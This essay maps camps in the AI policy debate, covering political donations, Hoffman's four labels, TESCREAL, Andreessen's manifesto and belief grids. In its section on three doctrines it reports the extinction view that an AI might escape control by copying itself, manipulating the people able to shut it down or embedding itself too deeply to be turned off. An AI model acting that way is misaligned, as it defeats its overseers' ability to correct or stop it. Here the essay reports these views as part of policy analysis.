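A person can profit from saying something true. If Andreessen would grow richer under light regulation, that does not prove light regulation is a mistake, and Hinton's pride in his work, if he has any, does not make AI safe. Rejecting a claim because of its source is a genetic fallacy. Sanders and Schneier come close to this fallacy when they discuss the doomsayers and mention Musk's reported views on who should have children, which have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control.

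It is also hard to infer motives from donations, as Brockman's case shows. He signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement on behalf of OpenAI in September 2026, after helping to fund Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Charlie Blaettler, whose organization, Guardrails Alliance, formed to counter it, told Reuters that some industry leaders only "pay lip service to regulation". OpenAI said the donation was personal, and Brockman had written in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Someone could consistently want one strong federal law and oppose fifty state laws, but someone who wanted no law at all could publicly claim the same position.

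One can tell the two apart by asking which federal law the donors would accept. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, told Areas Munhoz and Brody that his group wanted a federal standard but would leave the specifics to its advocacy arm. That is weak evidence for Blaettler's suspicion, since a campaign committee may have good reasons not to draft bills, but it is better evidence than the size of the gift.

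Both sides' motives can also be questioned. The accelerationists' complaint that large firms use regulation to shut out small ones is close to what Sanders and Schneier said about Altman. Anthropic has replied that its policies would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself and that the transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models. Whether or not that is convincing, if both sides have something to gain, their motives can't settle which side is right.

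The best defense of Sanders and Schneier is that most readers cannot check the claims themselves. Readers who can follow an argument about whether machines will seek power can ignore who is making it, but those who have to take an expert's word need to know whether the expert has a financial stake in the outcome, just as a patient would want to know that a drug company paid for a study. The Post followed this rule when it told readers about the funding of the group that ran the 2022 survey of researchers. This did not refute the survey, but it gave readers a reason to look at how the group had asked its questions. Voters who saw the Gober ad needed similar information but were given much less.

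### What donations predict

Where donors spend their money is a good guide to what they will ask of lawmakers. Leading the Future's donors oppose state AI rules, and the group backed Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who supports blocking such rules. Public First backed Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. CNBC reported, in a story republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that the companies were positioning themselves to shape the first national AI law. The two networks' positions show fairly well which of its provisions each would fight over.

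Donations are a much weaker guide to the views of the politicians who receive them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". The network's 41 wins are also less impressive than they look, because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI.

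Political spending also does not sort the industry into two groups. Super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, according to New York Times reporting cited by the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported that a former Trump aide planned a separate campaign of that size for the president's AI agenda. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. That is more than twice what they and their firm gave Leading the Future, so much of their giving may reflect party loyalty or interests other than AI. Their giving fits a tech-right pole better than one defined by AI alone.

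Donations are least useful for showing what donors believe. An FEC filing doesn't show when Amodei expects AGI or how likely Andreessen thinks a catastrophe is. The amounts can also change for reasons unrelated to belief. Brockman and his wife backed out of a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, and he called the group a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI employees had objected strongly after the Bores race. Judged by donations, Brockman now looks half as committed to the cause, although he may not have changed his mind about AI.

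## Maps drawn by people who take a side

Andreessen described the two sides of the AI debate about two years before he began funding one of them through Leading the Future. Other participants who have mapped the factions include an early investor in OpenAI, campaigners against superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field), and a former transhumanist who now attacks the movement. These writers want readers to join or distrust a camp, and where they draw the borders is part of their argument.

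### Hoffman's four camps

Reid Hoffman and the technology journalist Greg Beato published *Superagency* in January 2025. The title is their word for what happens when AI helps so many people do more that everyone benefits, including people who never use it. They count four "key constituencies" in the debate, and a favorable review, also titled *Superagency*, defines them. Doomers believe that in the worst case a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals might destroy humanity. Gloomers believe this fear distracts people from nearer risks such as job losses, disinformation and systemic bias. Zoomers believe the gains from AI will greatly exceed its risks. Bloomers believe AI can speed human progress but people must develop it mindfully.

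The camps' policies range from outright prohibition to limited constraints. Doomers want AI stopped, and zoomers want to "hit the gas pedal", as Knowledge at Wharton put it. The gloomers' worries suggest a policy of official controls on systems already in use. Bloomers accept some regulation, but they think AI will become safer and fairer fastest if many different people use it, so they want developers to have room to experiment. Hoffman counts himself a bloomer, and the consulting firm McKinsey has since used his labels in a survey.

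Griscom's *What Could Possibly Go Right?* reprints the book's introduction, where Hoffman gives his reasons. He starts with critics' past warnings that the printing press would spread heresy, the telephone would replace visits and the car would destroy family life. In 1961 *Time* reported labor experts' fear that automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", but American unemployment was lower when Hoffman wrote than it had been that year.

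He then argues that bans and pauses fail because people compete. Agreement is hard within a group, harder within a country and hardest across the world, and he thinks it gets harder still as a technology grows more powerful. He concludes that prohibiting a future people fear isn't enough, and that they have to build a better one that makes the bad one harder to reach.

Since nobody can foresee where AI will lead, Hoffman wants developers to release it, watch what happens and adjust, an approach OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". Developers can then change pace or direction when new evidence comes in, while a master plan commits everyone to early guesses. The book therefore rejects the precautionary principle, which treats a new technology as dangerous by default, and recommends testing AI against benchmarks before drafting new laws.

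This case depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. Early cars killed people, and later ones were safer partly because of lessons from those crashes. People who fear extinction think there would be no second attempt with a superintelligence outside human control, so the history of the telephone does not reassure them. Hoffman answers them better when he argues from competition, since a pause that only careful developers observe could leave careless ones in front. But even if a technology is hard to stop, it doesn't follow that anyone can steer it.

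The scheme also makes its author look moderate. Doomers and gloomers see different dangers, zoomers see gains, and only bloomers see both gains and dangers. Few readers will choose a camp that by definition ignores one or the other. The reviewer asked his readers which group "feels more reasonable" and sided with Hoffman.

The labels make people in the other camps sound more one-sided than they are. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block dangerous models and also expects AI to extend human life, so it fits the bloomer label as well as Hoffman does, though he would probably give governments less power. Knowledge at Wharton describes gloomers as seeing an "inevitable march" toward job loss, which would surprise the many ethicists who insist that nothing about AI is inevitable.

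Whether Hoffman is in the middle depends on the question. He accepts some regulation that a zoomer would resist, so the two camps do differ. But he agrees with the zoomers on whether to pause, the question that divided the field in March 2023. Long and the "warriors" essay address other questions, and both also put him with the people who want to go faster.

Hoffman discloses his seat on Microsoft's board, his past seat on OpenAI's, his part in founding Inflection AI and his firm's other AI investments, and he concedes that some readers will call his optimism hype. He replies that he invests because he believes AI can do great good, and that seeing it up close has strengthened this belief. An outsider cannot tell whether the belief or the money came first. Readers can use the disclosure to discount his optimism, but it does not cover how the four labels also favor him.

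### Three doctrines about superintelligence

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts by what they predict. Its four authors work for ControlAI or Conjecture, London organizations that campaign against building superintelligence. They care about predictions because governments may act on them. A country that expects the first superintelligence to rule the world might take extreme measures to stop its rivals, and a rival that expects an ordinary technological race would see those measures as an unprovoked attack.

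They call the first expectation the dominance doctrine. Its proponents, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expect AI systems to take over AI research soon. Whoever gets there first would then improve faster than everyone else, so even a small lead would keep widening. The leader could use its AI to design new weapons, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or defenses against nuclear missiles. It could then force all other AI programs to stop. Some proponents hope a coalition of democracies would use such a lead to negotiate instead.

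People who hold the extinction doctrine, including Yudkowsky, largely agree with the dominance camp about how fast and how powerful AI will become, but disagree about whether the winner could control what it had built. They think nobody is on course to solve the alignment problem, that of making an AI act on its operators' goals, before superintelligence arrives. In their view, an AI might escape by copying itself to other computers, manipulate the people able to shut it down, or become so embedded in armies and infrastructure that nobody dares to turn it off. They argue that an uncontrolled system would eventually take what people need to live, because most goals require energy and materials.

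The replacement doctrine covers people who expect AI to do some or most human work without overturning states or the economy or threatening human survival. Amadori and colleagues describe it as the most varied of the three. It includes LeCun, because he doubts that current methods will lead to AGI, and Andreessen, because he expects new jobs and a richer economy. It also includes people who fear almost total unemployment. One argument in this group, the "intelligence curse", is that automated economies resemble states that live off oil: rulers who can produce wealth without workers have less reason to educate them or respect their freedom.

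The strength of this map is how it separates dominance from extinction. It shows people who want to win the AI race and people who want to call it off as differing on one technical question, which a reader can follow as evidence comes in. Most news guides put these two groups at opposite ends.

The replacement doctrine is much weaker, because its members share only a list of things they think AI will not do. It includes both people who expect cheap goods and new jobs and people who expect democracy to collapse when workers lose their bargaining power. It also covers concerns about deepfakes, mass manipulation and companies escaping blame for their systems' decisions, so it would group most ethicists with Andreessen.

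The wide boundary affects Altman and Amodei too. Both predict very fast progress, but both have written essays about a future in which states and markets survive, and the paper counts those essays as replacement views. This hides a hopeful outcome for very powerful AI in a group made up mostly of people who expect slower progress. Readers who take superintelligence seriously are left with a choice between world domination and extinction, which suits a campaign to prevent superintelligence.

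The paper acknowledges that its camps overlap and that many people in the dominance camp also see a significant chance of catastrophe. Amodei appears in all three parts, for his essay on denying chips to China, his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe and his essay on AI's benefits.

### One family

Critics of the industry often argue that doomers and accelerationists belong together. The best-known version is the "family dispute" argument of Torres and Gebru, who introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to re-engineer the human species with technology, and the extropians were an organized transhumanist movement around 1990. Singularitarians welcome a runaway leap in machine intelligence, and cosmists imagine people merging with machines and spreading through space. Rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning that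 formed around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. The other two movements are effective altruism (EA) and longtermism, which grew out of EA.

Torres argued in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the seven movements grew out of one another and shared many members. Most of them look forward to a future of abundance, immortality and trillions of people living among the stars, and superintelligent AI would be the most direct way there. As it seemed to come closer, some believers began to fear that it would kill everyone and end that future, while others, such as Andreessen, thought the danger small. In Torres's view, doomers and accelerationists share a goal but disagree about the risks of pursuing it, and a moderate like the Future of Life Institute wants only to pause the project.

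The grouping is meant to explain why anyone is building AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits but thinks this doesn't fully explain the effort. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). That influence is hard to explain if doomers like Yudkowsky and companies like OpenAI are seen only as enemies.

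Torres can also cite the reasons cautious people give for a pause. Salon (2024) describes a pause as a way to buy time to make AGI safe. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* says longtermists are cautious partly because they want to be sure AGI leads to utopia.

The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, who belongs to the communities under attack, accepts part of this. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* lists assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, among them that human minds are not unique and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The term can help outsiders see assumptions that insiders no longer notice.

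But Republicans and Democrats still want different laws, and Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres's test can cause this problem because it counts anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Someone who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong would meet it even if they had no interest in leaving Earth.

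Brennan also told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be about as transformative as the internet, while many safety advocates expect it to kill everyone or bring immortality. Andreessen's own writing contains evidence for and against this description of him. He expects an "intelligence takeoff" and descendants living in the stars, but he also denies being a utopian and says change happens at the margin. The philosopher Seth Lazar had a different objection. He called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that the movement's power and racism justify some anger.

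The family grouping is most misleading on policy. Yudkowsky wants AI development shut down, while Andreessen thinks slowing it causes deaths. Torres, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so would side with Yudkowsky against Andreessen. Torres would answer that Yudkowsky wants to stop for different reasons. That is true, and the difference would matter if someone found a way to make AGI safe.

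*AI Doomer Doublethink*, a 2026 essay by the self-described skeptic Internet of Bugs, names four groups but soon suggests that three of them are a single camp. These three are the accelerationists, the doomers and the "cheerleaders", popular commentators who spread the doomers' message. The essay sets them against the skeptics, by which it means people worried about present harms such as false facial recognition matches and fake nude images.

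The essay tries to show that fear of superintelligence helps the companies building it. It lays out the doomers' argument for a ban and then continues it. No ban would hold in every country, and nobody could verify one, because training an AI leaves no trace like the radiation from a nuclear test. Only another superintelligence could resist a hostile one. Therefore "our side" must build one first, and the harm that companies do along the way becomes necessary.

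Doomers would reject the last step, because being first to build a superintelligence is no protection if nobody knows how to control one. With that step, the argument depends on the dominance doctrine, which holds that the winner can keep control. The essay attributes the argument to people who oppose the doctrine on this very point. ControlAI, one of the essay's main targets, co-wrote the paper that distinguishes the doomer view from the dominance doctrine.

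The essay is more convincing about the effects of warnings about superintelligence than about the beliefs behind them. Companies do cite China when they resist regulation, and frightening voters about superintelligence could make that argument more persuasive. The author doesn't claim to know whether groups like ControlAI mean to change the subject and says it makes no difference. By the end, though, the author no longer puts everyone in a single camp, and recommends "responsible AI Safety organizations" such as the French Center for AI Safety, which also work on future dangers.

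### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, merges his opponents into one camp more completely than anyone else in this section. His reasons begin with economic growth, which he argues makes every other good thing possible. He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and since populations are shrinking and resources are limited, technology is the only lasting source. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to society. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and he calls deaths that result from delaying it "a form of murder".

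If that is right, the reason for a delay hardly matters. Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and lists the names it has used. The list starts with "existential risk" and later includes "tech ethics", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "risk management" and "de-growth". His main example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle for preventing the 1,000 reactors that President Nixon wanted by 2000, and he thinks the same thinking now threatens AI.

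Andreessen's list groups together people who attack each other, since many ethicists dismiss talk of existential risk. Later in the section he adds more enemies, including regulatory capture and monopolies. Sanders and Schneier, whose work he condemns under another name, also oppose both.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have had a powerful case if he had stopped after the deaths AI might prevent. Andreessen's list of enemies also left no room for people who agree with much of that case. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims made for AI, has founded two AI companies. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he called himself a techno-optimist too and wrote that reaching a good future means recognizing the risks and working on them. Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that he was condemning ideas and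 not people, but he also wrote that people "captured" by these ideas suffer from resentment, which dismisses their disagreement without answering it.

Andreessen has since blamed people as well. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. The suspect had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence, and his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. According to Religion News Service, Andreessen wrote the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, although safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky partly blamed the accelerationists. On New Year's Day, Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) had reissued their 2023 discussion of the manifesto as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

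### Whether partisans merge their opponents

The five maps only partly support the idea that partisans see every shade of opinion on their own side and only one on the other.

| Mapmakers | Their own side | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and Beato | bloomers, set apart from the similar zoomers | doomers and gloomers, separated by what they fear |
| Amadori and colleagues | a single extinction doctrine | a dominance doctrine and a broad replacement doctrine |
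| Torres and Gebru | not on the map | seven movements in one bundle |
| Internet of Bugs | skeptics, undivided | three groups treated as one camp |
| Andreessen | techno-optimists, undivided | one list of enemies |

Only Hoffman and Beato divide the people near their own position. The others present their own side as united, which also helps their argument, because a reader who sees quarrels inside a camp may hesitate to join it. Andreessen's "patron saints" are the extreme case, a single alphabetical list of more than 50 names, from Adam Smith to the e/acc account BasedBeffJezos, with no sign that they might disagree.

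The claim that people who take a side merge their opponents holds up better, but Hoffman and Beato are an exception, since they separate doomers from gloomers and explain why the two disagree. Amadori and colleagues describe the dominance camp carefully but are vague about people whose views are further from their own. Distance may explain this more than hostility does, since the dominance camp reads the same forecasts as they do and a reply to it has to be precise. Torres can name seven movements partly because Torres once belonged to that world. Brennan, who still belongs to it, described parties where half the guests think the other half is "driving humanity extinct", though an outsider would see them as one group.

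Writers who take no side also put dissimilar people in the same camp. Long was trying to be fair when he grouped Gebru with a national security writer as "realists". Such groupings are therefore poor evidence of bias, and five maps are too few to establish a rule.

### How to check a partisan map

Someone who takes a side in the debate can still describe its camps accurately. Campaigners have good reasons to study their opponents, and the distinction between dominance and extinction is more exact than anything in the news guides of 2023. Readers can check the accuracy of such a map without knowing its author's motives.

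One test is whether the people in a camp would accept the description of them. Yudkowsky would accept most of what Amadori and colleagues write about the extinction doctrine, but not the argument the Internet of Bugs essay builds on his premises. LeCun would probably recognize himself in the replacement doctrine. An author may still write things the subjects dislike, as Torres does when tracing transhumanism back to eugenicists, but then needs to give readers evidence and not just a label.

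Asking the people in one camp about a particular law also helps show whether they agree. A moratorium would split the people in the TESCREAL bundle, so the bundle is a poor guide for a legislator counting votes. A historian asking why OpenAI exists might find it more useful than any list of policy positions. Prospect used it to explain the ideas behind the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. Its columnist told readers that he shared the critical purpose for which Gebru and Torres coined the term, which made his account easier to judge.

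The best evidence for a division between camps is that opponents agree on it. Hoffman, who invests in AI, and Internet of Bugs, who distrusts such investors, both separate fear of extinction from concern about present harms. Neither had any reason to help the other, so that division probably exists independently of their arguments. Brennan's list of what Yudkowsky and Andreessen have in common deserves more weight than the same list from Torres, because Brennan was trying to show that Torres was wrong.

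## The case for separate questions instead of camps

People who share a fear of extinction, or a concern about present harms, can still disagree about nearly everything else, though Hoffman and Internet of Bugs may be right that the two worries differ. Critics of faction maps therefore argue that each camp combines answers to several questions that people consider separately. A reader who knows only someone's camp will then credit that person with opinions they never expressed.

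Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, applied this argument to the supposed war between "ethics" and "alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They listed questions on which participants disagree, including whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work, whether intelligence can be measured as a quantity, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, how much control individuals should have over AI systems, and whether openly released models will become a serious risk. They accepted that the answers may correlate with the divide between ethics and alignment, but thought many people, including Andreessen, hold a combination of views that fits neither stereotype.

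### Six questions inside the labels

Most faction maps draw on some of the same six questions: how capable AI will become and how soon, how dangerous it is, how hard the danger is to prevent, who gains power, how much risk is worth taking, and which political party a person supports.

The labels "short term" and "long term" are misleading because they sound like forecasts but mostly express priorities. Bristow and colleagues objected to calling bias and discrimination "short term" problems, since these will persist for the foreseeable future. They also objected to calling loss of control a "long term" problem, since it could cause serious harm within a decade, and people with "long term" concerns may therefore expect that harm soon.

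Whether AI is dangerous and when the danger might arrive are also separate questions. GZERO Media reported that Bengio thinks people exaggerate the split among scientists over existential risk. By Bengio's account, he and LeCun agree that the risk is possible but differ about when it might come and whether industry can contain it. This is Bengio's description of LeCun's view, but it partly fits LeCun's interview before the Munk Debate, in which he called current language models unsafe and treated safety as an engineering problem. If Bengio is right, the two men argued on opposite teams even though they agreed that the risk is possible.

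Asking how hard the danger is to prevent separates people whom Long had trouble placing. In a comment on *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a reader pointed out that Altman and Yudkowsky both consider AI very dangerous and disagree mainly about whether developers can make it safe. Long accepted the point and distinguished two reasons for not worrying much about extinction. Andreessen and LeCun thought it unlikely, while Altman thought it was a real problem that developers would solve.

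As a test, Long then proposed asking whether the world should put vastly more money into solving the alignment problem. He guessed that Altman and Yudkowsky would say yes, and that Andreessen and LeCun would say no. The reader doubted this, because Altman could already have spent more of OpenAI's resources on alignment and seemed content with a fifth or less. The reader added that many people who voted no would deny that "the alignment problem" is a coherent thing to solve. A single question can therefore also bundle ideas, because anyone who answers it accepts the concept in it.

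On the question of power, the reader contrasted Bengio with Yudkowsky. Both fear extinction, but the reader thought Bengio was also fairly worried about what powerful people would do with AI, while Yudkowsky was "fairly relaxed" about it. Someone replied that Yudkowsky would be much less relaxed if extinction were not a threat, because his fear of extinction overshadows his worry about power. The reader partly withdrew the example, saying they had no special insight into Yudkowsky's views, and was only moderately confident that Yudkowsky worried less than Melanie Mitchell about issues like misinformation and the dominance of big technology platforms.

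The example is still useful because the exchange showed that the question about power can mean either how much Yudkowsky worries about corporate power or where it ranks among his worries. He could worry about it as much as Bengio does and still rank it far lower. Anyone who separates the questions has to say which one they are asking.

Willingness to take risks is the hardest of the six to infer from a label. Another of Long's readers, who worked on climate change, called themselves a little bit of a doomer and a little bit of an accelerationist. They thought AI might end the world, but they also saw about a 20% chance that climate change would end civilization or do worse, and feared that people could not deal with it without AI. Such a person can agree with a doomer about every danger of AI and still want it built, because they might accept a risk that they would refuse in a safer world.

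Party politics cuts across the other divisions. Bristow and colleagues found people on both the left and the right who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously, and people on both sides who do not. They saw this as a sign that the debate had not yet become partisan.

### What each map asks

The table shows which of the six questions each map explicitly uses to sort people and which it leaves implicit. A question is implicit if it could divide people within a pole but the map does not use it. Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk, drew his chart in 2024, and Stefan Schubert posted his under Long's essay.

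| Map | Questions it asks | Questions it leaves implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Long | how soon; how dangerous; who gains power | how hard to prevent; risk worth taking; party |
| Sanders and Schneier, on Schneier on Security | who gains power; which dangers matter | how capable and how soon; how hard to prevent; risk worth taking; party |
| Hoffman and Beato | which dangers matter; whether the gains are worth the risk | how soon; how hard to prevent; who gains power; party |
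| Amadori and colleagues | how capable and how soon; how hard to control; which country gains power | risk worth taking; party |
| Justen | party, for the tech right and MAGA poles | the other five, which enter through each tribe's shared beliefs |
| Schubert | how soon; how dangerous | how hard to prevent; who gains power; risk worth taking; party |
| Murray | time horizon; risk worth taking | how dangerous; how hard to prevent; who gains power; party |
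| Bensinger | how capable and how soon; how dangerous; how hard to prevent; part of risk worth taking | who gains power; party |

Some entries are debatable. For example, Long's realists fear powerful people, but he never asks whether doomers or boosters fear them too. The table still shows why two maps can classify the same person differently without either being wrong. Sanders and Schneier grouped Altman with Hoffman because they sorted by interests, while Long struggled to place Altman because his scheme left out the question of whether developers can solve the problem.

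Bensinger's map is a grid of statements, discussed below. Schubert and Murray each chose two questions.

### Two charts with two questions each

Schubert's chart plots the speed of progress toward AGI against how risky AI is. Long's three camps fill three of the corners, and the fourth, where progress is slow and AI is not very risky, looked empty.

Schubert put this down to a selection effect, since people who see little to gain or fear from AI seldom join the debate. A map based on famous participants will therefore show few people in that corner, even if many members of the public belong there. The people Axios calls "doubters" might fill part of it.

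His one example, Robin Hanson, expects great changes but not soon, and is in the corner only because the chart is about the near future. If the horizontal axis measured how capable AI will ever become, Hanson would move across the chart without changing his mind. "Speed" therefore combines the question of when AI will advance with the question of how far it can, and a person who thinks AGI is eighty years away ends up on the same side as one who thinks it is impossible.

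The vertical axis has a similar problem, because "risky" covers both extinction and lost jobs. Someone who expects AGI within three years and fears mass unemployment would be placed beside Yudkowsky. Schubert wondered about naming the slow and risky corner after "non-existential risks", which would be less flattering than "realist" but would make the meaning of "risky" depend on how fast someone expects AI to advance.

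Even so, the chart explains all three alliances in Long's table. Doomers share the fast side with boosters and the risky side with realists, which explains two of them. Realists and boosters are in opposite corners, yet they agree that extinction should not be a priority. An urgent fear of extinction usually requires believing both that powerful AI is near, which realists reject, and that it is dangerous, which boosters reject. The third alliance therefore follows from the first two questions, as long as few people would worry about a distant AGI, which Bengio said he would.

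Long used three named camps and a list of their coalitions to describe this pattern, but it also follows from people's answers to two questions, without naming any camps. The same two questions also predict that people with the one combination of answers no camp holds would side with the realists on speed, with the boosters on risk and with both on extinction.

Murray's quadrant crosses time horizon with risk appetite. Schubert's questions are both about what will happen, so new evidence could in principle move anybody on his chart. Risk appetite, however, is a value, the amount of danger a person will accept in return for a benefit. Two people could agree on every forecast, including the chance of a disaster, and still disagree about whether to go ahead. More evidence about AI would not settle their dispute, so debating it as a scientific disagreement will not resolve it.

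If "time horizon" means how far ahead a person looks, the four cells would resemble familiar camps. Among people with a small appetite for risk, those with a short horizon would want to limit the harm AI does today, as ethicists do, and those with a long horizon would want to prevent a future catastrophe, as doomers do. A large appetite with a short horizon would suit a company rushing to release products, and with a long horizon it would suit an accelerationist who hopes humanity will settle space. But "time horizon" could also mean how soon a person expects powerful AI, and then the cells would hold different people. Yudkowsky would have a long horizon in the first sense, because he worries about the whole future of humanity, and perhaps a short one in the second.

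Appetite for risk is also hard to observe, because the policy a person favors depends on both how dangerous they think AI is and how much danger they accept. One investor might favor rapid development because she thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. Another might favor it even though he thinks the chance is one in five. Only the second has a large appetite for risk, but a reader who knows only that both want to go faster would put them in the same cell.

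### How much four labels can record

Two yes-or-no questions can divide people into four groups, so four labels can record complete answers to at most two such questions. Long's three labels can record complete answers to only one.

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers, so each of four labels has to cover two on average. With five questions each label covers eight combinations, and with all six it covers sixteen. For example, a reader who hears that someone is a doomer may learn that the person expects powerful AI soon and thinks it dangerous, but not whether the person thinks research could make AI safe, distrusts the companies building it, or would accept a small risk for a large benefit. Those three open questions allow eight kinds of doomer, who would give a legislator quite different advice.

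Yes-or-no answers are a simplification, since people hold most of these beliefs to some degree. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, a website that collects public figures' answers, lists Yudkowsky's estimate as "almost certain" and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's as "about even". If the question were only whether the risk is serious, both would count as a yes. The site also simplifies Bostrom's answer. He said the risk was bigger than 5% and lower than 95%, which is closer to declining to give a number than to choosing the middle.

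The 32 possible combinations of answers show how much information camp labels could lose, but the actual loss depends on how closely people's answers correlate. If everyone who fears extinction also expects AGI soon, distrusts engineers' promises and wants a pause, one label records all four answers. Some combinations are also incoherent, so nobody holds them. A defender of camps can therefore reply that most of the 32 combinations describe no one.

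Bristow and colleagues gave this reply some support. They thought the quarrel between ethics and alignment came partly from disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. A person's estimate of that probability influences how urgent they find the problem, how they want to divide money and attention, which laws they consider proportionate and whether they believe the other side is sincere. If one belief influences so many others, a label that records it is very useful.

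But Bristow and colleagues named a second source of the divide that does not depend on the first. They wrote that alignment researchers mainly express utilitarian values and try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Two researchers could agree that the chance of losing control of AI is 5% and still disagree about what to work on. Bristow and colleagues also thought that differences in background and privilege might explain some of the difference in values, and it is hard to see how any question about AI would capture that. Only surveys of people's opinions can establish whether answers to the separate questions go together.

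### Bensinger's grid of beliefs

A more radical alternative is to drop the labels. In *AI Views Snapshots* (December 2023), Rob Bensinger complained that people discussing AI risk on Twitter kept asking which tribe a person belonged to. He thought the discussions would go much better with "more concrete claims, details, and probabilities". Bensinger worked for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his opponents applied one of these labels to him.

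He drew a grid with statements down the side and probability ranges, from under 1% to over 99%, across the top. People mark how likely they think each statement is and which answers they think a reasonable, informed person could give. Many of the statements concern what he calls "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He uses this term instead of the vaguer "AGI".

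The first few statements are about capability and timing: that STEM+ AI is physically impossible, that it will exist by 2035, and that it will exist by 2100. The next ones are about danger: that within ten years of STEM+ AI's invention, AIs will be able to disempower humanity, that they will do so in that time, and that the first STEM+ AI will do so within three months.

The grid's statements on prevention cover whether people could in principle build vastly superhuman AI that reliably produces very good outcomes, and whether researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem to keep anyone from ever building world-endangering AI. They also cover whether technical research is more useful than policy work and whether governments will be reasonable. Two statements are about values. The first is that if AI wiped out humanity and colonized the universe, the future would go about as well as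 if humanity had survived. The second is that never building STEM+ AI would be an unprecedentedly huge tragedy.

The best feature is the separate statement about whether AIs will be *able* to disempower humanity. In most divisions of the debate into camps, a person who expects AI to become that powerful sounds like a doomer. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, answered that AIs would be able to disempower humanity but would not do so.

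Tang's grid started the kind of conversation Bensinger had hoped for. Another respondent immediately identified their two largest disagreements, which were over Tang's confidence that researchers would solve enough of the alignment problem and that governments would be reasonable. Tang cited growing coordination among policymakers, AI laboratories and journalists. The respondent agreed that these groups were waking up, but expected powerful AI too soon for them to bring the risk below 10% in time. Within a few messages, two people who might have just labelled each other had narrowed part of their disagreement to how quickly governments would act compared with how quickly AI would improve.

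Tang also predicted that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but not by 2100, which looked like a mistake. Taken literally, the three statements about timing allow only four coherent combinations out of eight: STEM+ AI is impossible, it is possible but will not exist by 2100, it will exist by 2100 but not by 2035, or it will exist by both dates. Tang's answer was not among them. When someone asked, Tang explained that AI would help human scientists improve so much that the best of them would overtake it again. Because the definition compares AI with the best humans, a system could meet it in 2035 and fail it in 2100 without getting any worse.

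Readers built an online version of the grid, a printable one, and a spreadsheet that compares recorded answers. One reader noticed a view of Bensinger's that the label "doomer" would have concealed. Bensinger thought policy work was probably more useful than technical research, which the reader found "a little worrying" from someone at an organization devoted to technical work.

Some of the grid's limits come from its wording. One respondent decided that humanity remains in power as long as most governments collect taxes and spend them on things like roads and hospitals, and at least half of the world's energy serves purposes that particular people want. Another asked whether a friendly AI that took over and created a decent world would count as disempowering humanity. If people read "disempower" differently, the boxes they mark may not show whether they agree.

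The statement about the first system taking over within three months combines two claims, that AI will improve very quickly and that it will be hostile. A respondent suggested separating them. Someone who expects a sudden leap in ability but trusts the resulting system has to give the same low answer as someone who expects slow progress. Bensinger found the same fault in labels.

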